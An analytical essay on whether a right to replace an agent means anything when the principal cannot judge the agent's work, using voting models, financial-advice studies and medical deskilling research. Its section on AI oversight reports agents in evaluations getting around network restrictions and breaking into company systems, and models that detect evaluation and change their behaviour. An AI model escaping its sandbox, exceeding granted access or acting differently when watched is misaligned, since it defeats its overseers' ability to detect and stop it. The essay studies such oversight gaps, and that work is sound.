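# Whether a Right to Replace an Agent Means Anything Without the Ability to Evaluate It

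## What a right to replace an agent is, and what using it requires

People often hand power over their affairs to someone or something else, such as a government, a doctor, a fund manager or, lately, an AI system. Most of these arrangements give them a right to replace whoever holds the power, and both political theory and economics treat that right as a basic safeguard against neglect and abuse. The reasoning gets much more complicated when people cannot see how well the job is going.

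Retirement advice shows how hard it is to use a right to replace an agent without being able to evaluate the agent's work. A client who is unhappy with an adviser can leave. In the United States, an adviser violates a legal duty to the client by enforcing a contract term that unreasonably limits the client's right to end the contract, according to Interactive Brokers' *Spotlight Advisory Fee Agreements*. But the client needs a reason to leave. In 2012 Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), published a study of 64 pieces of retirement advice that real clients had obtained from advisers they found themselves. ASIC graded each piece against benchmarks developed with a 12-person reference group, and rated 39% poor, 58% adequate and only two pieces good. By contrast, 86% of the clients rated their advice as good quality, 5% rated it as poor,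 and about 81% trusted it "a lot", according to the investment site InvestSMART.

Peter Kell, an ASIC commissioner, found this unsurprising, since people who thoroughly understand personal finance are less likely to need a planner. In other fields too, people delegate partly because they lack a skill, and the same lack makes it hard to check the work. Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality, or whether it was necessary, even after receiving it. ASIC's *Review of SMSF establishment advice* (November 2025) found that 62 of 100 files of advice on setting up self-managed retirement funds failed to show that the adviser had met the duty to act in the client's best interests. ASIC used risk indicators to pick the files, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary advice.

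Clients can usually judge some of what an agent does. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed 1,274 Australians videos of actors playing two rival advisers. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect advice, and participants chose which to follow. They chose correctly 83% of the time, and more than 90% on paying down debt. They did much worse on fund fees and diversification.

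The participants' ratings of the two advisers are more worrying for anyone who relies on the right to leave. Advisers who were right on the two easy topics and wrong on the two hard ones, starting with an easy one, were rated about as trustworthy and competent as advisers who had been right every time. Advisers with the reverse record were rated below everyone except those who had given only bad advice, though both groups had been right half the time. The setting was artificial, with actors, a single sitting and small prizes, so the size of the effect in a real advisory relationship is uncertain. Still, the participants judged advisers by the part of the work they understood, and an adviser who knows this can choose to give good advice on that part and neglect the rest.

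### Principals, agents and what stays hidden

Economists call the client a principal and the adviser an agent. An agent is a person, organisation or AI system that acts for a principal, and the principal is a person or group that may replace the agent. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, calls A accountable to B if A is understood to have an obligation to act in some way on B's behalf, and if formal or informal rules empower B to reward or sanction A for doing so well or badly. Employees are accountable in this sense to employers, chief executives to their boards, and elected politicians to voters. Neither condition requires B to know how well A has done.

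One such power is the right to replace, the principal's recognised power to end an agent's role and put another agent in its place. It is often the only significant power the principal has, since a voter, for example, cannot cut a minister's pay after a bad year. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) calls it the principal's "ultimate tool", and its examples include voters, boards that fire chief executives, and patients who switch providers. A client can usually leave on any day, while voters must wait for the next election unless the law allows a recall, a vote to remove an elected official before the term ends. A recall makes removal quicker, but it does not by itself help voters judge when removal is a good idea.

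A principal often cannot observe an agent's conduct (how hard the agent works, and in whose interest) or quality (the agent's ability or underlying motives). Economists call the problem of hidden conduct moral hazard and the problem of hidden quality adverse selection. ASIC's study suggests why the two can be hard to tell apart. Some of the advisers had not properly investigated their clients' circumstances, and about a third of the plans contained no cash-flow projections (for valid reasons in some cases). A client with a thin plan cannot tell whether the adviser did not bother to do better or was unable to. The difference matters because the threat of dismissal may make a lazy adviser work harder, but a client whose adviser is incompetent can only solve the problem by finding a different one.

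Kartik and colleagues put both problems into one model. A politician is either a good type, who always works, or an opportunist, who values office and dislikes effort. Only the politician knows their own type and effort. Voters see performance, which depends partly on effort and partly on chance. Performance is a signal, meaning something the principal observes that may carry information about the agent's quality or conduct.

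### Formal and effective accountability

*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) distinguishes formal accountability from effective accountability. Formal accountability is the right to retain or replace an agent. Effective accountability is the better conduct that this right induces, which in the paper's model is the amount of effort a politician chooses. A country can have a great deal of formal accountability but very little effective accountability.

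The right to replace an agent can benefit a principal through an incentive effect, in which agents behave better because they might lose their place, and a selection effect, in which the principal keeps good agents and removes bad ones. The incentive effect depends on what agents expect, so a principal may benefit from it for years without dismissing anyone. The selection effect requires the principal to actually decide whom to keep and whom to remove, and to do so better than chance.

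Ashworth and colleagues use a small numerical example to show that the two effects need not rise together. A politician serves one term and then faces a challenger, and the winner serves a second and final term. Each candidate has a 60% chance of being high quality. The voter sees only the public goods produced, which depend on the politician's effort and quality and on luck. If the first-term politician works very hard, average output is 39 for a high-quality politician and 38 for a low-quality one. With moderate effort, the figures are 37 and 35. In the final term, the winner makes no effort because there is no further election to win, and output is 36 under a high-quality politician and zero under a low-quality one.

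If office becomes valuable enough that the first-term politician works very hard instead of moderately, the voter's expected first-term output rises from 36.2 to 38.6. But strong and weak politicians then produce nearly the same results, so the voter learns less from those results, and the chance of having a high-quality politician in the final term falls from about 76% to about 69%. Over both terms, the voter's total falls slightly, from about 63.7 units to about 63.5, even though effective accountability went up.

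The loss is tiny, and Ashworth and colleagues chose the numbers to produce it, but the condition behind it is more general. The conflict arises when extra effort improves a weak politician's results more than a strong one's, because the difference between them is then harder to see. If extra effort helps the strong politician more, the voter benefits from both the harder work and being able to recognise quality more easily.

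Given enough time, selection can also make up for weak incentives. Suppose, in the model of Kartik and colleagues, that politicians strongly dislike effort or care little about the future, or that performance reflects effort poorly, so that no threat of removal could keep opportunists working all the time. Voters still eventually replace every opportunist who takes office, until they find a good type whom they keep for ever. This is about as optimistic a result as the theory of replacement offers. It depends on an explicit assumption that working and shirking produce different patterns of performance, even if the difference is small.

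### Five conditions for using the right

How much a principal must know before a relationship counts as accountable is partly a matter of definition. Fearon's test counts an adviser as accountable even to a client who understands none of the advice. Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999), in *Elections and Representation*, set a stricter test, under which voters must be able to discern whether a government is acting in their interest and sanction it accordingly. The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos (2018), in *Accountability Claims in Constitutional Law*, quotes that definition and divides the ability into four conditions for retrospective voting, which means keeping or removing incumbents based on how things went while they held office. An earlier draft, *Discounting Accountability*, explains each condition more fully.

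Voters must first know the incumbent's record. Stephanopoulos generally means actual knowledge here, since a party label tells voters little about what a politician has done in office. They must then judge the record. No single standard is correct, but the further their judgments are from the evidence, the less the evidence can affect the vote. They must also attribute responsibility, which is easy for a politician's own stated positions and hard for outcomes with many causes, such as growth or crime. Finally, they must vote on this basis rather than on party loyalty or promises. Stephanopoulos finds that American voters mostly don't meet these conditions in the settings that matter to the Supreme Court.

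Failing at a single step is enough to let an agent escape accountability. Stephanopoulos imagines voters who know the state of the economy and judge it sensibly, but attribute it to the stock market instead of the president. Their votes then hardly respond to the economy, so the president isn't held accountable for it. ASIC's clients seem to have failed mainly at the judging step, since they had the advice and thought it was good. Had they waited to see how their savings did, they would still have had trouble separating the effect of the advice from that of the market, because market movements can make a bad plan do well or a sensible one do badly.

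A principal who fails at one of these steps may still use the right, perhaps often. Voters who misjudge the record or blame the wrong person produce what Stephanopoulos calls a distorted form of retrospective voting. Agents then risk removal, but the risk has little to do with how they behave. Frequent dismissals are therefore poor evidence that a right to replace is working.

A fifth condition belongs beside these four: the principal needs some estimate of how the replacement would do. Even a correct verdict on the incumbent does not settle whether to make a change. Ashworth and colleagues build this comparison into the voter's decision. Write *p* for the voter's initial probability that the incumbent is high quality, and *q* for the same probability for the challenger. Let *L* be the number of times more likely the observed results are under a high-quality incumbent than under a low-quality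 one. The voter keeps the incumbent when

*L* ≥ [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*q* / (1 − *q*)].

The right decision on the same record can depend on the challenger. If both probabilities are 60%, the right-hand side is 1, and the voter should keep the incumbent unless her results count against her. If the challenger's probability rises to 75%, the right-hand side rises to 2, and mildly good results are no longer enough to keep her. If it falls to 40%, the right-hand side falls to about 0.44, and a sensible voter will keep her even if her results were somewhat disappointing.

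Suppose a client had somehow recognised a poor plan and picked a new adviser at random from a pool like the one ASIC sampled in the advice study. The new advice would have been poor about two times in five, and good about one time in thirty. Leaving would still have helped on average, because most of the rest was adequate, but probably by less than the client hoped, even before counting the trouble of switching. The prospects are worse in Kartik and colleagues' model when good politicians are scarce and incentives are weak. Newcomers then almost certainly shirk, and voters become reluctant to replace anyone.

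### What it is for the right to mean something

The right to replace an agent may still be worth keeping for a principal who meets none of these conditions, depending on what the right is for. Most of the economic literature studies two benefits, better agents (selection) and better conduct (incentives). Both ordinarily require the principal's decisions to be related in some way to what agents are like or what they do.

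A peaceful transfer of power from one government to another requires the losers to leave office, and it matters little whether the voters judged them well. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that elections can do no good unless those who control the government want to keep holding elections and every party is willing to comply with the results. Protection from permanent rule is a separate benefit, which means that nobody can keep the position indefinitely against the principal's will. A hereditary monarchy may pass on the crown peacefully for centuries without giving its subjects this protection.

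The right may also matter for the principal's standing. A patient who can dismiss her surgeon remains in charge of what happens to her body, even if she cannot tell whether the surgeon is any good. This reason for valuing the right does not depend on patients choosing surgeons well, so evidence that they choose badly does not defeat it, but it also gives no grounds for expecting better surgery.

There are three main answers to what the right is worth to a principal who cannot evaluate the agent. The first is that it is worthless, because the principal cannot tell which agents deserve removal, and the agents know this. The second is that it still has value, because some of its benefits, such as a peaceful way to remove someone from power, do not depend on judging performance correctly. The third is that the principal can make up for the missing judgment with visible outcomes, competing agents,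 or an intermediary, which is a third party that judges the agent and reports to the principal. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives the example of news media, which are well informed about governments but have no formal power to sanction them, and voters, who have that power but may lack the information.

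## The case that the right is empty when performance cannot be judged

Przeworski, Stokes and Manin (1999), in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, the book in which *Elections and Representation* appeared, make a fairly cautious claim about voters who know little. If citizens don't have enough information to evaluate a government, they argue, the threat of losing the next election is not sufficient to make it act in the public's best interest. A threat can fall short of this and still do some good. Anyone who thinks the right to replace is empty needs a stronger argument, with four premises:

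1. The right helps a principal only through selection or incentives.
2. Selection helps only if the principal removes bad agents more often than good ones.
3. Incentives help only if agents who behave badly run a greater risk of removal than agents who behave well.
4. A principal who cannot evaluate agents removes good and bad ones, and diligent and negligent ones, equally often.

If all this is true, the right is worth nothing to such a principal, even one who uses it every year. Many defenders of the right deny that selection and incentives are its only benefits. Przeworski has argued that even choosing rulers by coin toss could keep the peace. But if there are no other benefits, the argument depends on how little the principal knows, and few principals know nothing. The clients in ASIC's study were poor judges of a whole financial plan, but the Australians who watched videos of rival advisers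 could usually tell good advice on paying down debt from bad.

### Choosing between good and bad agents

A simple model shows how much a principal gains from a weak signal. Suppose half of all agents are good, with work worth 1, and half are bad, with work worth 0. The principal cannot see which kind they have but receives a signal with accuracy *q*. If the signal is good, they keep the agent. If it is bad, they replace the agent with one drawn at random from the same population.

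The first agent is good and gets a good signal with probability 0.5*q*, which contributes 0.5*q* to the expected quality of the work. A bad agent who gets a good signal contributes nothing. The signal is bad half the time, and the new agent is then worth 0.5 on average, which contributes another 0.25. So the expected quality is

0.25 + 0.5*q*.

When *q* is 0.5, the signal is no more informative than a coin toss, and expected quality is 0.5, the same as if the principal had no right to replace anyone. Expected quality rises to 0.55 when *q* is 0.6, and to 0.75 when the signal is perfect. Even a perfect signal doesn't raise it to 1, because the principal can replace the agent only once and the new agent may also be bad.

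Replacing an agent usually involves some loss, if only the trouble of finding another one. Suppose the loss is 0.1. After a bad signal, the probability that the agent is good is 1 − *q*, so keeping the agent is worth 1 − *q*. A new agent is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A rational principal therefore replaces the agent only when *q* exceeds 0.6. In general, *q* must exceed 0.5 by more than the loss from replacement.

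A principal with a signal of accuracy 0.55 knows something about the agent but should ignore it and keep everyone, so the right does nothing for selection. Acting on bad information can be worse than having no right at all. A principal who loses 0.1 with each replacement and decides whether to replace agents by coin toss ends up with an expected quality of 0.45.

### Giving agents a reason to behave well

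Now suppose that all agents are alike and that the signal correctly shows, with probability *q*, whether the agent behaved well. The agent values keeping the position at 10 and loses 3 by behaving well, through effort or forgone benefits. The principal keeps the agent after a good signal and removes the agent after a bad one.

An agent who behaves well stays with probability *q*, and one who behaves badly stays with probability 1 − *q*. Good behaviour therefore raises the chance of staying by 2*q* − 1. It is worth the cost only if

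(2*q* − 1) × 10 ≥ 3,

which requires *q* to be at least 0.65.

At an accuracy of 0.6, good behaviour raises the agent's chance of staying from 40% to 60%. That increase is worth 2 to the agent, but behaving well means giving up 3, so the agent behaves badly. A weak signal can therefore do nothing for incentives even when it helps selection slightly. The same accuracy raised expected quality from 0.5 to 0.55 when the principal was choosing between good and bad agents and replacement was free.

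If replacement is free, every gain in the signal's accuracy improves selection a little, but this agent's conduct doesn't improve until accuracy reaches 0.65. In a population of agents who differ in how hard they find it to behave well, conduct would improve more gradually, with the most conscientious agents responding first.

Which benefit needs the more accurate signal depends on the numbers used. If the agent valued the position at 30, an accuracy of 0.55 would be enough to make good behaviour worthwhile. But when all agents are alike, a principal who loses 0.1 by dismissing one gets no better replacement, so agents may doubt that the principal will dismiss anyone.

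### Setting a standard and keeping to it

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models how voters can use the threat of removal against politicians who all have the same abilities and preferences. Dismissing one never brings in a better one, so the only purpose of dismissal is to make incumbents work. In each term, the incumbent sees how favourable the circumstances are and then chooses how much effort to make. Voters see only performance, which is the product of circumstances and effort, and they re-elect the incumbent if performance reaches a standard.

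The incumbent then makes just enough effort to reach the standard if circumstances are good enough that keeping office is worth it, and otherwise makes none. If voters set the standard too high, she gives up and uses her term for her own purposes, and if they set it too low, she can stay in office with little effort.

A one-term simplification shows how much voters lose when they can't see the circumstances an incumbent faces. Suppose she will make at most one unit of effort to keep her job, and circumstances are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If voters set a standard of *K*, she can reach it whenever circumstances are at least *K*, which happens with probability 1 − *K*. Voters then get *K*(1 − *K*) on average, which is highest, at 0.25, when *K* is 0.5. If they could see the circumstances, they could demand the full unit of effort every time and get 0.5 on average. Ferejohn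 expects the same pattern more generally, with officials able to extract more from office for themselves as their information advantage over voters grows.

Ferejohn also concluded, mistakenly, that voters should keep the same standard for ever. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also titled *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, showed that voters do better if they become more lenient over time. An easier standard later makes office more valuable now, so incumbents work harder in their early terms. In the example Gieczewski and Li solve completely, the incumbent's chance of re-election starts at 50% and rises towards about 68%. The basic mechanism still holds, so voters can get politicians to work without ever observing their effort.

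The mechanism requires voters to judge the incumbent by the right measure. Ferejohn considers the case where voters judge only by what they personally received. The incumbent then needs to satisfy only whichever majority demands the least. Voters outside that majority gain by asking for less, so voters undercut each other until they ask for nothing. The incumbent can then do no work, even though every voter knows exactly what they received. Voters can regain control by agreeing to judge the incumbent on an index of overall performance, but overall performance is usually harder to observe than what one personally received.

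Voters must also be willing to carry out the threat to remove an incumbent after a bad term. In Ferejohn's model, as Gieczewski and Li explain, they lose nothing by doing so, because the bad performance is already in the past, the replacement would be identical, and later officeholders behave the same either way.

This indifference disappears if politicians differ even slightly, as Fearon showed in his 1999 chapter. Voters who look ahead will then elect whichever candidate they expect to do better next term. Suppose an incumbent has neglected her duties, but voters still think there is a 55% chance that she is a good politician and only a 50% chance that her challenger is. Removing her would warn her successors, but it would also mean choosing the candidate less likely to be good. The voters therefore keep her, and an incumbent who foresees this has less reason to meet the standard. The voters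 might be better off if they could commit in advance to punishing her, but on election day they have no reason to do it.

Przeworski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which voters always believe the challenger is better. No incumbent can then win re-election whatever she does, so each one takes as much as she can while in office. They doubt voters are that gullible, because voters can learn something from an incumbent's record about how she would perform in future.

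Under Fearon's result, an incumbent who wants to keep office still has a reason to look like a good politician, as the opportunists do in the model of Kartik and colleagues. But that reason is only as strong as the voters' ability to tell good politicians from bad ones. Fearon's argument also suggests that someone who judges agents poorly can't easily compensate by applying a crude rule strictly, because the rule will be hard to keep whenever it means dismissing an agent who looks better than the alternative.

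### When delegation wears away the ability to judge

These models treat the accuracy of the signal as fixed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that delegation itself makes the principal a worse judge. People maintain their ability to judge a kind of work largely by doing it, and they stop practising when they hand it to an AI system. In the article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may gradually become less able to notice what a contract has left out.

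Suppose that, in the model, the accuracy of a principal's signal starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.03 each year. After six years it is 0.62, and the agent no longer has enough reason to behave well. A year later it is 0.59, and replacing an agent after a bad signal is no longer worthwhile. The rate of decline is invented, but the principal's formal right would stay the same whatever the rate. Ashworth and colleagues likewise found that effective accountability can vary even when institutions do not.

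The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The system then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the about three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the system in place.

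Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

Other things could explain at least part of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, which may be regression to the mean. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If doctors had only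 lost unaided skill, one would expect the AI to make up for it, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed as well.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. A Norwegian trial has since found none. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after stopping. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

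The Norwegian result does not prove that skills are safe. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them performed very few procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might then be temporary. That would be good for patients, but it would help a principal less, because the principal needs to judge the AI system while it is in use and the skill would return only after the system was gone.

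Both studies measured how well doctors find polyps themselves, and neither tested whether doctors would notice the AI getting worse. The two abilities are probably closely related, since a doctor who can't see a polyp can't tell that the AI has missed it. But doctors might also learn that the AI is failing from later test results or from colleagues.

### The authority to stop an AI system and the ability to check it

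Several papers from 2026 apply the argument to AI systems by separating the authority to stop a system from the ability to tell whether it needs stopping. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that different parties now hold them. AI companies build the systems and decide what to do with them. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings, but they cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate only within their own borders. The paper holds that someone has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while it still makes a difference, and are accountable for failing to do so.

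One reported incident shows how authority can be useless without detection. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the evaluations and could presumably have ended them at any time. But although its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

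However, people sometimes restrict a system they cannot evaluate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify COMPAS's secret method, but it still required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Rost rates the power to correct or halt such tools as adequate, and accountability for them as strained.

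COMPAS would be easy to check if its owner disclosed the method, since it predicts reoffending only slightly better than untrained volunteers do. Rost argues that disclosure is not enough for the most capable AI models, some of which can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost expects that as the gap in ability between a system and its overseers widens, oversight that depends on following the system's reasoning will weaken more than oversight that intervenes from outside. If so, people could keep the right to replace an AI system long after they had lost the ability to judge when to use it. Rost's expectation is a hypothesis based on six cases rated by one person, and the cases with the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest institutions, so either could explain the weaker oversight.

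Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating heavily to AI does not by itself leave people powerless, because they may keep effective decision rights and options for replacing the systems. The danger they describe is that AI capabilities grow faster than the combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

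The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene without guaranteeing that they will know when to. None of these papers estimates how well people actually judge the systems they oversee, so the papers make it plausible that people are losing this ability but don't show how much of it they have lost.

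### How much information is enough

The right to replace an agent is empty when the principal has no information at all about the agent. If a good signal is equally likely whether the agent is good or bad, and whether the agent behaved well or badly, using it to decide whom to replace cannot improve selection or incentives. Setting a stricter standard or dismissing agents more often doesn't help.

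The right need not be empty for a principal who knows a little. In the incentive model, good behaviour costs the agent 3, and a principal can make up for a weak signal by making the position more valuable. The position must be worth at least 3 / (2*q* − 1) to the agent, which is 15 when accuracy *q* is 0.6, 30 when it is 0.55 and 150 when it is 0.51. At 0.5, no value is high enough. Any principal who judges better than chance can therefore use this remedy, though it may cost more than the better conduct is worth. Ferejohn's voters also get more out of their politicians when office is more valuable, but only up to a point.

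A principal can also combine signals. The majority of five independent signals, each 60% accurate, is right about 68% of the time, which is enough to pass both thresholds in the model. The gain is smaller if the signals tend to be wrong together, and it disappears if they are always wrong together.

An example from Przeworski and colleagues shows how much the right to replace a government can achieve when voters are partly ignorant. A government chooses between two policies, one of which is better for voters in good conditions and the other in bad conditions. The worse policy always brings the government private benefits worth 3, while the better one brings only slightly more than 1. Re-election is worth 2, so the government chooses the better policy only if it has to in order to win. Voters know how well off they are but may not know what the conditions were.

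Without that knowledge, voters must set one standard for all conditions. If they demand 5, a government in bad conditions cannot deliver it, so it takes the private benefits instead. If they demand 3, a government in good conditions can choose the wrong policy and still win. The table shows what voters receive. The averages assume that good and bad conditions are equally likely.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Average |
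|---|---|---|---|
| No election | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Voters demand 5, conditions unknown | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Voters demand 3, conditions unknown | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Voters know the conditions | 5 | 3 | 4 |

An election raises the average from 2 to 3 even if voters cannot see the conditions, half the gain it would produce if they could. Przeworski and colleagues rightly use this example to show that politicians will sometimes escape control, but voters in it who cannot fully judge a government still benefit from being able to remove it.

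These voters have one important advantage: they know how well off they are by the time they vote. The buyer of a credence good often doesn't know even that. A client who won't find out for another twenty years whether a retirement plan was good has no result to compare with a standard. Until some other signal arrives, the client is in much the same position as voters with no election.

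## The case that the right has value even when performance cannot be judged

The argument that the right is empty assumes that the right can help a principal only through better agents or better conduct. The philosopher Karl Popper defended elections without this assumption. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) criticizes political thinkers from Plato to Marx for asking who should rule instead of how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

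This defence works even if voters are wrong, and Popper does not assume that they are usually right. He calls dismissal by majority vote merely the best procedure invented so far, and defends it by arguing that dictatorship is certainly evil, whether or not democracy is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that his theory did not require a well-informed public, or even an ill-informed one with some collective wisdom. One of his examples is ostracism in ancient Athens, where citizens could banish someone purely as a precaution, without a trial and without regarding the person as guilty.

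Popper added to his judgment-free defence, however, by appealing to the incentive and selection effects, which depend on how well voters judge. In an essay for Der Spiegel, *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), he argued that a government has a strong incentive to keep people content if they can throw it out. He also wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", and he disliked proportional representation partly because voters find it hard to hold any one party in a coalition responsible. Adam Przeworski has made a version of the defence that requires no judgment at all.

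### Taking turns by coin toss

Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), imagines a country where a coin toss decides whether the incumbents stay or leave. The winners govern, take what they can for their supporters up to a constitutional limit, and must toss the coin again when their term ends. Przeworski accepts that incumbents have no electoral incentive to behave well, since their conduct does not affect their chance of staying. But he argues that both sides may prefer the coin toss to fighting.

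Suppose that in each term the winners take 0.7 of a pie and the losers get 0.3. The coin is fair, and each side values the next term's pie at 0.9 times this term's, the following one at 0.81 times, and so on. Fighting is worth 4.5 to each side. A side can expect 0.5 on average in each future term, so all the future terms together are worth

0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5.

A side that has just lost gets 0.3 + 4.5 = 4.8 by accepting the result, more than the 4.5 it would get by fighting. Winners whose term has ended can expect 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 from tossing the coin again. If they refuse and the losers respond by fighting, the winners get only 4.5. Each side therefore has a reason to follow the rules even if no outside power enforces them.

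If the losers always lost, accepting defeat would be worth only 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, and they would fight. They accept defeat now because they might win later. The coin does not have to be fair. A side that wins each toss with probability *p* gets 3 + 3.6*p* by accepting a loss, which is at least 4.5 if *p* is at least about 0.42.

Splitting the pie equally for ever would also be worth 5 to each side, but Przeworski argues that no contract can cover every situation, so somebody has to decide whatever it leaves open. A side that held that power permanently could weaken the other until the contract no longer protected it. The two sides therefore settle what they can in a constitution and take turns controlling the rest.

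The argument applies only to sides that can hurt each other. If the weaker side would get only 2 from fighting, it would accept 3 forever, and the stronger side would not need to offer it a turn. A client who lost the right to leave a financial adviser would likewise not start a war, so the right does not keep the peace between them, and the argument gives the client no reason to value it. The argument might extend to rival factions in a company or a trade union, which can do each other serious damage.

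Przeworski thinks elections keep the peace only under some conditions. By his estimates, a democracy with an income per head below $1,000 would last about eight years on average, while no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. He considers income by far the most important factor, but democracies were also more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. This fits the idea that people accept defeat when they expect a turn in power, although a lack of deep conflict might by itself explain both the easy changes of government and the peace.

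### What voting adds to a lottery

Przeworski gives a reason to have a discretionary right to replace the government even if a coin toss can keep the peace. He argues that voting is a way of "flexing muscles", because each side learns from the count roughly how many people the other could bring to a fight.

In the example, suppose fighting is worth 6 to the larger side and 3 to the smaller. With a fair coin, the larger side would get only 4.8 by accepting a loss, so it would fight. It accepts a loss only if its chance of winning is at least five in six. At those odds, the smaller side gets 3.6 by accepting a loss, which is more than the 3 it would get by fighting. A lottery can therefore keep the peace between unequal sides only if somebody weights it by their strength. Elections do this roughly, because the side with more supporters tends to win more often.

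For this to work, voters need to know only which side they are on, not how well the government has performed. Przeworski admits that the number of voters on a side is a worse guide to its strength once armies are professional. But election results still show who would rebel and against what, which he notes dictators need secret police to find out.

If everyone always votes with their own group, the smaller group loses every time and would rather fight. So the argument works only if some voters change sides, though they don't need good reasons. According to course notes from Pomona College, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels think democracy is good because it moves power between parties at random while the losers wait their turn. The notes conclude that electoral districts should be as competitive as possible, to produce more turnover.

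The losers' hopes don't need to be accurate either. Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, restates his view that defeats are always temporary as long as democracy survives. Americans who thought the 2000 election was a disaster could look forward to 2004, and when that turned out even worse, to 2008. In an interview with Gultasli, *Professor Przeworski*, he calls elections a "siren song" because people keep expecting to win next time and get what they were promised. In the example, a side that wins 30% of the time but believes it wins 45% will accept defeat peacefully. Poor judgment can therefore help keep the peace, although a side that underestimates its chances may fight when it shouldn't.

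### Turnover without judgment

Replacing agents regularly also limits how long each one has to build up power. The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the American constitution in the 1780s, wanted bans on re-election and very short terms, sometimes only a year. Przeworski explains in the interview that they feared elites would capture power and use it for themselves. A ban on re-election removes officials on a fixed date without anyone having to decide whether they have done well.

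This kind of rotation can also protect a single client. Suppose half of all advisers are bad and a client cannot tell which. If she keeps one adviser for ten years, she has a 50% chance of ten years of bad advice. If she switches after five years to another adviser picked at random, the chance falls to 25%. She should still expect five bad years on average, and switching has its own drawbacks, but it may be worthwhile if ten bad years would ruin her and five would not.

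The best evidence on how turnover affects countries comes from *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024), which covers presidential and parliamentary elections around the world between 1946 and 2018. It compares countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. Chance largely decides who wins such close elections, so this is about as near as real politics gets to Przeworski's coin toss. The paper finds that turnovers improved several measures of a country's performance.

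The researchers had reasons to expect the opposite. As they point out in a summary for VoxEU, new leaders often have less experience, and a change of government can make policy less predictable and disrupt the civil service. In the earlier model of good and bad agents, replacing someone at random cannot raise average quality, so the benefit probably has another source. In an earlier version of the study, Pons, Marx and Rollet (2022) found that differences in the challengers' characteristics did not explain it. Turnovers also improved governance and reduced perceived corruption. The researchers suggest that recently elected leaders work harder because they care more about their reputation.

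If that is right, a lottery might not bring the same benefit. A leader who is kept or removed by chance has no electoral reason to build a reputation, and reputation matters for re-election only if voters can learn something about the leader's performance. So the study supports changing leaders from time to time when voters will later judge the new ones, but it provides much less support for rotation among agents whom nobody can judge.

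Term limits have one clear advantage over a discretionary right, because people often don't use the right. Przeworski reports that presidents who can and do run again win two times out of three, and that most presidents leave office because of a term limit. But a term limit forces out good presidents along with bad ones. It also removes re-election as a motive in the final term, as in Ashworth and colleagues' example, where the second-term politician made no effort.

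Przeworski also estimates that a parliamentary democracy can expect to last 72 years and a presidential one only 21. He thinks the most likely reason is that presidents rarely leave office because they lost an election. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive. If he is right, though, being able to vote a government out helps a democracy last in a way that a fixed departure date does not.

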